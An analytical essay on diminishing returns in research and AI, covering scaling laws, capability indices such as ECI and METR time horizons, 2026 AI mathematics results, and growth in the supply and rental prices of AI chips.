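A more general problem is that formal research spending captures only a fraction of innovative activity, as Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon point out in *Is Growth Additive?* (2026). A mechanic who improves a machine on the factory floor doesn't appear in any research budget. If companies gradually moved such work into laboratories, recorded effort would rise faster than actual effort.

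Errors of this kind would have to be very large to overturn the conclusion. Suppose the true effort behind Moore's law rose only fourfold instead of 18-fold. With λ at 1, β would then be about 0.09, which is still positive. For β to be zero, effort could not have risen at all in 43 years, which is hard to believe of the chip industry. The finding also does not rest only on chips or on one country. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund that applied the same method outside the United States. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* considers the results alongside complementary evidence from other papers and reaches the conclusion in its title.

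It is less clear why research productivity fell. The easy discoveries may have come first, but Jones and colleagues list two other explanations from earlier work. In one, each generation of researchers has more to learn before contributing. In the other, knowledge has come to spread less easily from leading firms to the rest. That would lower measured productivity without making ideas harder to find, and a change in policy might reverse it. The fitted β combines all these effects, so it shouldn't be treated as a constant of nature.

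### Percentage gains and absolute gains

Another criticism accepts the data but disputes the benchmark. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why percentage growth should be the test of whether ideas are getting harder to find. Measured in absolute terms, chip research looks far more productive than it used to be. The number of transistors added per year rose about three-millionfold while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each researcher added roughly 165,000 times as many transistors as before.

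Both descriptions are correct. With a β of 0.19, absolute gains per researcher rise in proportion to A^0.81, while percentage gains per researcher fall in proportion to 1/A^0.19. The percentage measure is the right one for judging whether exponential growth can continue, but not obviously for judging whether research is worth its cost.

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, went further and argued that productivity has never grown exponentially for long. He studied total factor productivity, which is A measured as Solow's residual. If US productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has since risen by about 0.0245 every year. This was 2.45 percent of the total at the start but only about 0.9 percent by 2019, because the same amount was being added to a larger total. On this view, the slowdown in US productivity is an illusion that comes from expecting exponential growth.

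Philippon tested this by fitting a straight line and an exponential to the years 1947 to 1983, then using each to forecast 1984 to 2019. Both fitted the earlier period about equally well, but the straight line predicted the later period well while the exponential overshot. In data for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, the exponential's ten-year forecasts had errors 30 to 60 percent larger on average than the straight line's. Even Taiwan, known for its rapid growth, followed a straight line.

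Academics like to use the microscope, which speeds up later medical research, as an example of one invention helping the next. Philippon's theoretical argument is that this benefit is limited unless the new medicines in turn help to build better microscopes. He also calculates that if the productivity boom of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier, exponential growth would make labour productivity today twice as high, which he finds implausible. Additive growth would make output only about 15 percent higher. He grants that chips are different and describes Moore's law as probably better than linear but worse than exponential, which corresponds to a β between 0 and 1 if research effort is held constant.

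When productivity grows additively, income still rises by a larger amount each year, because higher productivity also leads to more capital per worker, as in Solow's model. The percentage growth rate, however, falls towards zero. For the United States between 2020 and 2060, with a constant population, Philippon's additive model implies that output grows to 1.59 times its starting level, while the exponential model implies that it doubles.

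Jones and colleagues repeated the comparison on US data from 1890 to 2022, using a statistical method that updates the probability of each model as its forecasts succeed or fail. The data before 1960 were inconclusive. By 2022 the probability of the additive model was close to one, even for someone who started with a strong belief in the exponential model. They acknowledge that neither model may be exactly right, and that they could not reject models that curve upward less strongly than the exponential.

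The yearly increments also change over the record. They roughly tripled between the 1930s and 1950, and Philippon finds earlier jumps in British data, in the late 1600s and around 1830. Jones and colleagues call growth "conditionally additive" in a later abstract of their paper. Straight lines that get steeper every century or so still form an upward curve, and someone looking at several centuries might reasonably fit an exponential to it.

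According to a critique cited by a commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear*, exponentials fit longer-run data better in a fair comparison, and the straight line's advantage in recent data comes more from assumptions about random errors than from the trend. The later paper only partly addresses this. Its main specification still assumes errors of constant size for the additive model and errors that grow with productivity for the exponential model, although the result holds under several other changes to the method.

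The idea production function can also produce something very close to a straight line. Suppose that β is 3, near the estimate for the whole economy, that λ is 1, and that research effort grows by 3 percent a year, a rate chosen for illustration. Starting from the same growth rate in 1947, the two models give these levels of productivity:

| Year | Additive growth | Idea production function |
|---|---|---|
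| 1947 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1983 | 1.88 | 1.79 |
| 2019 | 2.76 | 2.71 |
| 2060 | 3.77 | 4.15 |
| 2100 | 4.75 | 6.21 |

Up to 2019 the two models never differ by more than about 5 percent. After that they diverge, because growth settles at 1 percent a year in one and keeps falling in the other. So Philippon's data are strong evidence against Romer's assumption that β is zero, but much weaker evidence against Jones's equation with a large β.

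Rising research effort is also a problem for additive growth. If β is 1, technology grows by a fixed amount each year when effort is constant, but effort has grown, so the yearly additions should have grown too. Philippon acknowledges this and suggests that returns to research might diminish very strongly, or that additional research might go into a greater variety of products instead of better ones.

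### If research effort stops growing

Research effort can grow because the population grows or because a larger share of people do research. The share has a maximum, so with human researchers alone, lasting exponential growth in technology requires exponential growth in population. (AI systems that do research would remove this particular limit, though not diminishing returns themselves.)

When research effort levels off, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate gradually declines because the same number of researchers face increasingly hard problems. If the economy was on its steady path, the growth rate halves after 1/(λ × g_R) years, where g_R is the rate at which research effort had been growing. This halving time does not depend on β, and it is shorter if effort had been growing faster.

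For chips, with λ = 1 and effort that had been growing by 6.7 percent a year, the halving takes about 15 years. The table shows what would happen to transistor density without physical limits.

| Years after effort stops growing | Doubling time of density | Density, constant effort | Density, if effort had kept growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 4 years | 36 | 180 |
| 30 | 6 years | 300 | 33,000 |
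| 45 | 8 years | 1,300 | 5.9 million |

A 1,300-fold improvement is less than a four-thousandth of what continued growth in effort would have brought, though it would still be remarkable in almost any other industry. The difference would hardly be noticeable for the first few years.

The speed of the decline depends on λ, which is hard to estimate. The history of chips gives only the ratio of λ to β, so a λ of 0.5 with a β of about 0.1 fits equally well. With those values, the growth rate would take 30 years to halve instead of 15.

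## Do AI models show diminishing returns to computation?

Every widely used formula for AI training has diminishing returns to computation. The dispute is over how fast the returns diminish, which depends largely on how one measures a model's ability. Ten times the computation may reduce prediction error by a tenth while raising the score on a suitable test from 20 to 80 percent.

### The scaling-law formula

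A large language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text. Researchers call its prediction error the "loss". A loss of 2.3 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.6 corresponds to five. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to the computation, the data and the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values.

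Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early version in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). For training computation C, they found

loss = constant × C^(−0.05)

The exponent is an elasticity, so one percent more computation lowers the loss by about 0.05 percent. The formula has no minimum loss above zero, so all of the error is reducible. To halve it, a developer needs 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord does the same calculation for data and parameters. Halving the loss takes 11 doublings of the data (about 2,000 times as much) or 13 doublings of the parameters (about 8,000 times as many), if nothing else is in short supply.

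OpenAI's models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much computation as the one before. By the 2020 formula, each step lowered the loss by only 19 percent, yet users could easily see the difference.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 stands for error that no model can remove, because people can continue most sentences in more than one way. The 2020 results had led developers to put most of their extra computation into larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow in roughly equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With roughly the same training computation,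 it outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but about a fifth of the data.

The table applies the 2022 formula, assuming that developers always choose the best mix of parameters and data.

| Training computation (operations) | Loss | Reducible part | Fall in loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.329 | 0.639 | – |
| 10^22 | 2.139 | 0.449 | 0.190 |
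| 10^23 | 2.005 | 0.315 | 0.134 |
| 10^24 | 1.911 | 0.221 | 0.094 |
| 10^25 | 1.845 | 0.155 | 0.066 |

From the first row to the last, the total loss falls by 21 percent, while its reducible part falls by 76 percent. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 30 percent of the remaining reducible error, so halving that error takes about 90 times the computation instead of a million times. Ord draws the opposite lesson from the 2022 results, pointing out that the loss falls more slowly than a power law predicts, which makes the scaling even worse than in 2020. Both descriptions fit the table, because the total loss flattens as it approaches the floor.

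Which of the two matters more depends on whether small improvements near the floor are useful. *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* mentions evidence that such improvements are useful in other kinds of generative models. When researchers retrained these models for classification, their classification performance kept improving even as the original loss approached its floor.

### Returns to data

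The 2022 formula shows diminishing returns in the economist's sense. For a model of Chinchilla's size, doubling the data from 1.4 to 2.8 trillion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.029, and a second doubling lowers it by 0.024. Even with unlimited data, the limited number of parameters would keep the loss from falling below 1.77.

In *The Importance of Diminishing Returns* (Econlib, November 2024), the economist Scott Sumner illustrated diminishing returns with economics textbooks. Someone who fully absorbs ten good ones knows a lot of economics, but Sumner doubts that absorbing another hundred would even double that knowledge. He connected this with a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's new model Orion had fallen short of the company's hopes and that three leading developers were seeing diminishing returns.

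The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied in the comments that AI researchers had quantified these diminishing returns long before and used them to plan their models. When researchers said more data would help, they meant ten or a hundred times more, not ten percent. Gwern also thought developers were far from running out of data. Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that many of them used, left out Twitter entirely. Published papers described training on a few million books, while Google Books held the text of perhaps a few hundred million. A developer with a billion dollars could also license archives or pay graduate students to write.

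Those sources would postpone a shortage, but exponentially growing demand would soon use up any fixed stock. Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If data has to grow with roughly the square root of computation, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, developers need about twice as much data each year. At that rate, a stock of text a hundred times larger than what they use now would last less than seven years.

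Better use of data could stretch the supply. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering the text used in initial training gives a one-time boost, but that developers may be able to keep producing data for the later stages of training and partly automate its production. One researcher they cite, Beren Millidge, argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Few people outside the companies know how much they spend on data for the later stages, so the returns to it remain largely unmeasured.

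### Reinforcement learning and computation at answering time

Since 2024, developers have put much more computation into reinforcement learning and into reasoning at answering time, neither of which the original scaling laws cover. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A model can also write out a long chain of reasoning before it responds, which uses additional computation for every question.

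When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published charts of the model's accuracy on a difficult high-school mathematics competition. Accuracy rose in a fairly straight line with the logarithm of the computation used, both in training and at answering time. As Ord points out in *The Scaling Paradox*, equal gains in accuracy therefore required exponentially more computation, which computer scientists usually take as a sign of a brute-force method.

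On many reasoning tests, a model's score rises from about 20 to about 80 percent when it uses 100 times as much computation to answer. Scores cannot exceed 100 percent, but the odds of a correct answer have no upper limit. In this example, the odds improve 16-fold, from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1, which means they grow in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.6. Returns still diminish by this measure, but much more slowly than for prediction error.

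Training also differs in that a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over all its users, while the cost of a longer answer recurs with every question. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord cited a preview version of OpenAI's o3, which used an extraordinary amount of computation on a puzzle that a person would solve for less than $5. The returns to reinforcement learning are harder to judge because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, companies have not published most of their scaling laws for it.

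### Two measures of capability

Prediction error is a poor guide to what a model can do for anyone, so researchers have built broader measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Overview* into one number. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind it:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

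A statistical procedure uses the table of scores to jointly estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The scale is fixed by convention so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150.

Cunningham and colleagues find that the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training computation, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase in computation. Plotted against the logarithm, the index looks close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude, so equal additions of computation bring fewer and fewer points.

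The same 15-point gain can look large or small depending on the benchmark. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The two are equally difficult, but scores rise more steeply on ARC-AGI as models improve. A model needs about 13 more points to go from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML. At 15 points per tenfold increase in computation, that means roughly eight times the computation for ARC-AGI and 200 times for WeirdML.

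METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a different measure called the time horizon. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to complete them. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports that METR's original study found the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months.

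Exponential growth over time does not mean that returns to computation have stopped diminishing. *The Scaling Paradox* cites Epoch AI's estimates that computation grew about fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. Together they made effective compute grow about 12-fold a year, or 4.3-fold in seven months. So the horizon doubled each time effective compute rose 4.3-fold, an elasticity of about 0.48. As with the Cobb-Douglas firm described earlier, the input simply grows faster than the output. At that rate of input growth, the horizon would have to double every 3.3 months before returns stopped diminishing in this unit. (The estimate covers training only, and leaves out the growing use of computation at answering time.)

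### Why neither measure settles the matter

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the gently rising ECI chart and the steeply rising time-horizon chart show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes. In METR's data, a model's horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6 percent of tasks it completes. Progress that looks roughly linear when plotted as the share of tasks completed therefore looks exponential when plotted as the horizon.

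Lewis argues that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, so a steady gain in ability lets a model handle exponentially longer tasks. This explanation has little to do with AI. How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR's engineers completed some tasks from their own daily work about ten times as fast as the people METR had hired for comparison.

Treating the horizon as a linear measure of capability also leads to odd conclusions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes would make a minor version update a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis adds that these estimates have wide margins of error because the newest models are near the upper end of METR's range of tasks.

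The ECI avoids that absurdity, but its straight line depends partly on an assumption. Under Epoch AI's formula, going from 27 to 50 percent on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 50 to 73 percent. Other curves can fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently. The choice of benchmarks matters too, because researchers keep designing new ones to separate the latest models. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, which might explain part of an apparent acceleration that year. METR's tasks may have a similar fault, since its suite combines very short tasks with longer ones that separate models more sharply.

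Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges could inflate the index. The slope against computation may also include some of the gains from better methods, because models trained with more computation are usually newer.

These objections mostly don't affect the ranking of models. A model that scores higher than another on dozens of tests is probably more capable. But nobody can tell from either chart whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down without first deciding what one unit of capability means.

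### From reliability to task length

The time horizon has a mathematical connection to reliability that gives it some meaning beyond the choice of axis. Suppose that a task consists of many steps, a model completes each with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of completing n steps is p^n. Sinha and colleagues solve this for the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

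n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Between the second and third rows, the model improves by less than one percentage point on a single step, but the task it can finish becomes ten times as long. Scores on a test made of short questions would barely change, though an employer who wanted to hand over a whole project would certainly notice the difference.

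This arithmetic alone cannot cancel diminishing returns. For a reliable model, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. If the error rate were inversely proportional to computation raised to the power 0.05, task length would be proportional to computation raised to the same power, and doubling the task length would again take about a million times the computation. The growth in task length that METR recorded implies that errors on these tasks have fallen much faster with effective compute than errors in predicting text.

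Ord has proposed a similar model for AI agents, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a human would need to do the task. Sinha and colleagues tested whether the chance of failure stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The experimenters supplied both the facts and the plan, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

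They first tested models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without reasoning in writing. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. The larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, and the benefit of size showed no sign of diminishing. The researchers declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family. Even the best model fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns.

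With constant 99 percent accuracy, it would have reached 69 turns, so its accuracy must have been lower or declined along the way. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors these earlier answers contained, the more errors a model made later. Larger models were just as prone to this, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not.

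The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written reasoning, very large models could not do more than six. With written reasoning, GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Sampling many answers and taking a majority vote helped only slightly, so the return to computation at answering time depends heavily on how a model uses it.

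Adding numbers from a list is very different from managing a software project. Real tasks vary in difficulty from step to step, and a worker who notices a mistake can often go back and fix it. The formula would underestimate performance if mistakes get corrected and overestimate it if one mistake leads to others.

### Ord, Altman, Chollet and Gwern on the same curve

Ord's "scaling paradox" is that scaling has worked spectacularly even though scaling laws imply very poor returns. If accuracy is defined as the inverse of the loss, the required computation rises with the 20th power of accuracy. Ord thinks better algorithms reduce the computation needed at every level of accuracy by some factor but don't change the exponent. He resolves the paradox by arguing that AI progress has been impressive per year but not per unit of resources. Developers could increase their spending enormously, and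 the possible rewards were large enough to justify it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, largely agrees with this description in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, but draws a far more optimistic conclusion. He writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He also claims that the social and economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows super-exponentially, so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

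A simple example shows why that second claim matters. Suppose each tenfold increase in computation adds one unit of intelligence. If each unit triples value, value grows more slowly than computation and returns diminish, whereas if each unit multiplies value by ten, value grows in proportion to computation. "Super-exponential" means that the multiplier itself rises with each unit, so that it eventually exceeds ten and returns to investment increase.

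Altman's essay gives no data on value. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that AI companies' revenue grows around threefold a year, while training computation grows four- to fivefold. Those rates imply that ten times the computation brings about five times the revenue, which is good business but still shows diminishing returns. However, revenue understates value because users often gain much more from a chatbot than they pay for it. Some companies' revenue, including Anthropic's, has also grown much faster.

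The AI researcher François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, questions whether intelligence can keep rising. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined it as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. Efficiency has an optimum, so intelligence defined this way has an upper bound, and a system close to it has little left to gain. The floor of 1.69 in the 2022 scaling law is a bound of this kind for predicting text.

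Chollet's argument is sound for the quantity he defines, but a bound on efficiency does not limit total output. A power station cannot turn more than all of its fuel's energy into electricity, but building more stations still produces more electricity. An AI system at the bound could likewise run faster, have more memory or be copied a million times. The definition also does not show how far present systems are from the optimum. Lewis describes chess as a field where they may be close. The best engines would almost always draw against each other from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers start them from unbalanced positions to find out which is better.

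Gwern's *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* argues that complaints of "diminishing returns" to scaling are informative only if they mean that results have fallen below the known power laws, since returns have diminished from the start. This definition can be tested. A model with ten times the computation of its predecessor should gain about 15 ECI points, and one with 70 times, like the early GPT models, about 28. If the tenfold step feels less impressive than the earlier ones did, scaling may still be working as expected. Gwern raised this possibility about the disappointments of late 2024, when developers had not yet built data centres large enough for another hundredfold step.

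### Mathematics in 2026

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking important milestones directly instead of combining them into one number. Open problems in mathematics are suitable milestones because their difficulty does not depend on who designed the test. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems changed from open to solved on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of them years before.

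Progress was much faster in 2026. In August an internal version of OpenAI's model Astra solved ten major open problems, using tokens that would have cost roughly $2,000 in total at an existing model's prices, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. On October 6 OpenAI released solutions to at least 372 of about 4,000 long-standing problems it had given its agents. The average solution used about as much computation as three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Ninety of the solved problems were among the 500 most important in mathematics by one ranking, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

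Counts of solved problems would overstate progress if AI mostly solved ones that few people cared about. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found a similar pattern in software security, where discoveries of severe flaws had accelerated less than discoveries of minor ones. METR also judged that discovery in mathematics was probably accelerating. Submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas in less than a year, but the value of the additional work was hard to quantify. METR considered a crude measure of progress, which is how fast people solve problems from existing lists, such as David Hilbert's list of 1900 or Ben Green's 100 open problems.

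The solutions that OpenAI released are strong evidence against inferring from the flat loss curve, or from Orion, that AI was about to stall. Ord did not make that inference. The solutions don't undermine his distinction between progress per year and progress per unit of resources, because OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train the model. The results fit Altman's picture somewhat better, because a moderate gain in capability can turn a worthless failed proof into a valuable correct one. They show no sign of Chollet's bound in mathematics, and Gwern's test can't be applied without the computation figures.

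Costs at answering time do show diminishing returns across problems, because a developer, like Ricardo's tenant, gets the cheapest gains first. The ten problems solved in August cost about $200 each at list prices. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. This solved one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, at thousands of times the cost of an ordinary open problem.

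How quickly AI models will solve more of the problems depends on how similar the problems are in difficulty. OpenAI's agents solved about 9 percent of the 4,000 problems. If the share solved rose as steeply with training computation as it does on ARC-AGI, a model with about five times the computation would solve half of them. If it rose only as steeply as on WeirdML, solving half would take about 80 times the computation. OpenAI has not released the list of problems its agents failed to solve, so outsiders cannot yet estimate how steep the rise would be.

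## Can the supply of computation keep growing exponentially?

If AI needs between five and 80 times as much training computation to solve half of those open problems, when it solves them depends on how soon a developer can get that much computation. At the recent pace of about fourfold growth a year, a fivefold increase takes 14 months and an 80-fold increase takes a little over three years. If growth slowed to 50 percent a year, the fivefold increase would take about four years and the 80-fold increase about 11.

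The computation that buyers acquire each year follows a simple identity:

growth in computation = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Growth in the supply of computation equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in price-performance, which is the amount of computation that one dollar buys. Each growth figure is a multiple, so a 60 percent rise in spending counts as 1.6. The identity is true by definition, but it separates two factors with different limits. Spending cannot outgrow the economy for long, while price-performance depends on engineering and perhaps also on how much people spend.

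### Where the growth has come from since 2023

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips of each kind companies buy and what they pay for them. Its quarterly figures, in constant 2025 dollars, add up as follows.

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in price-performance | Growth in computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× |
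| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.63× | 1.91× | 3.1× |

In 2024 buyers got more computing power mostly by spending more. In 2025 better chips added more computing power than extra spending did, because customers of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, were moving from its Hopper generation (which includes the H100) to Blackwell.

Over the three years, price-performance rose by about 49 percent a year, so the price of an operation fell by about a third each year. Coyle and Hampton had found that it fell by only 17 percent a year for graphics processors up to 2022. The gains over the three years came in spurts, with almost none until mid-2024. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that price-performance has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s. That rate, 32 percent a year, is probably safer for a forecast because it covers a longer period.

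More recent figures show slower growth in the total. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

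The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Both figures count all the chips sold to date. Li's index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when an agent works on a long task, with about 262,000 tokens already in memory. Such work depends heavily on the size and speed of memory and on the links between chips, and Nvidia improved these more than it improved arithmetic speed. By this index, one of its newest Blackwell chips, the GB300, can do the work of eight H200s, the last of the Hopper chips.

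Agent capacity will probably not keep growing at this rate. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. Once recent sales make up most of the total, the total cannot grow much faster than sales do. The gain from the GB300 to the first Rubin chip is also smaller, about 2.2-fold. The index is calculated from specifications, and when Epoch AI checked it on one large Chinese model, Kimi K3, GB300 chips delivered about half the predicted output.

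### Why each operation gets cheaper

Computation has become much cheaper even though AI chips have become more expensive. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and its H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, but the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar.

Chips have become more powerful partly because manufacturers keep making transistors smaller and fitting more of them on each chip, as Moore's law describes, though this takes ever more research effort. Chips have also become more specialised. Much of an ordinary processor's circuitry selects and schedules instructions, because the processor has to run any program. AI training consists largely of multiplying large tables of numbers, so designers can fill a chip with units that do little else.

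Lowering precision also speeds up computation. A computer can store a number in 32 bits (binary digits) or, less precisely, in 16, 8 or 4. Halving the number of bits about doubles the number of operations per second, and AI models tolerate the loss of precision well. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, so it gives roughly an eightfold gain. Epoch AI thinks developers have already captured most of this gain and have little or no room to go lower. The 49 percent figure excludes it, because that figure measures operations multiplied by the number of bits in each. Developers who also lowered their precision did better than 49 percent a year for a while, but they can't repeat that gain.

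Faster arithmetic also helps less when memory cannot keep up. To produce each token of an answer, chips must read the model's parameters from memory. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, takes about 0.9 milliseconds to read them for each token, whether it is serving one user or hundreds. For requests of moderate length, arithmetic becomes the limit only above about 870 simultaneous users. Below that number, doubling the speed of arithmetic without speeding up memory would gain very little.

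### Wright's law

In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of an aeroplane falls as a manufacturer builds more of them. Each doubling of the total number built lowered the cost by about the same percentage. Economists call this an experience curve, or Wright's law:

cost per unit = constant × (cumulative production)^(−w)

With w = 0.4, for example, each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by 24 percent. The cost falls because workers get better at the job, engineers find and fix faults, and a larger market justifies better equipment.

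The recent history of AI chips fits such a curve. The price of an operation fell by about a third a year, while the total computing power ever sold grew 2.6- to threefold a year. The price therefore fell 22 to 25 percent with each doubling, which gives a w of about 0.4. But a rule that costs fall by a third every year fits equally well, because the logarithm of cumulative production rises steadily over time when production grows exponentially. The fit therefore doesn't prove that production caused the fall. The choice of unit also contributes to the fit. If a designer doubles a chip's speed, that both raises production measured in operations and lowers the cost per operation, even if nobody in the factory has learned anything.

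The two explanations give very different forecasts if spending stops growing. Suppose w is 0.4 and spending grows by 70 percent a year for a long time, then stays constant. If costs fall with time alone, a dollar buys about 34 times as much computation ten years later. Under Wright's law it buys only 3.4 times as much, because each doubling of cumulative production takes longer than the last.

If spending keeps growing, Wright's law leads to the same result as Kurzweil's model with diminishing returns. The growth rate of price-performance settles at w/(1 − w) times that of spending, here two-thirds. Price-performance then grows about 42 percent a year if spending grows 70 percent, but only about 3 percent if spending grows 5 percent. So spending and price-performance, the two factors in the identity, may not be independent, and a forecast that slows spending growth but keeps price-performance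 growing at its old rate could be too optimistic. Price-performance probably depends only partly on this spending, though, since chipmakers also learn from making processors for phones and other products.

### Why rents rose while chips improved

Many companies rent computing time instead of buying chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of renting an H100 chip on a one-year contract rose 38 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By March it was almost impossible to find an H100 to rent for any length of time. Until late 2025, most people in the business had expected H100 rents to drop as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived.

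The latest prices for one-year contracts in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* are for April 2026, when most were priced between $2.10 and $2.70. That is below the $2.70 to $3.40 of early 2023, so the rise reversed only part of an earlier fall. The rise was still remarkable for a chip more than three years old.

The company's composite index for the H100, which combines contracts with other rental prices, hardly moved. It was $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 the following March, and the latest reading is $2.82. SemiAnalysis explains that firms renting out chips on demand usually sell out rather than change their posted price, which they keep for long periods, so utilisation is a better sign of a shortage than price.

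Memory became more expensive too. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types were on course to reach four to five times their level of a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the added cost, and some operators delayed or abandoned new installations because the expected profit had shrunk, which made the shortage worse. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the US Federal Reserve found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that demand from data centres had raised the prices of direct inputs such as memory chips, and that software prices had also risen. Together these effects were large enough to raise headline inflation.

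The rent of an H100 can rise even while the cost per operation falls from one generation of chips to the next. The rent depends on how many hours of computing are available this month and how much people will pay for the last of them. SemiAnalysis lists Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, at $3.68 an hour, about 30 percent more than the H100. By Nvidia's specifications, the B200 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second, so each operation costs about 43 percent less. Switching to a B200 would have more than offset the rise in H100 rents, but B200s were sold out as well.

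Supply responds slowly because factories take years to build, while demand can jump in a few months. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to produce tokens with a given model was growing 3.4-fold a year, and that demand at constant prices was growing about tenfold. If each 1 percent rise in price reduced demand by 1 percent, the price would have to nearly triple every year to balance the two. Rents rose much less. Epoch AI calls its demand figures highly uncertain, and users can also switch to smaller models when prices rise.

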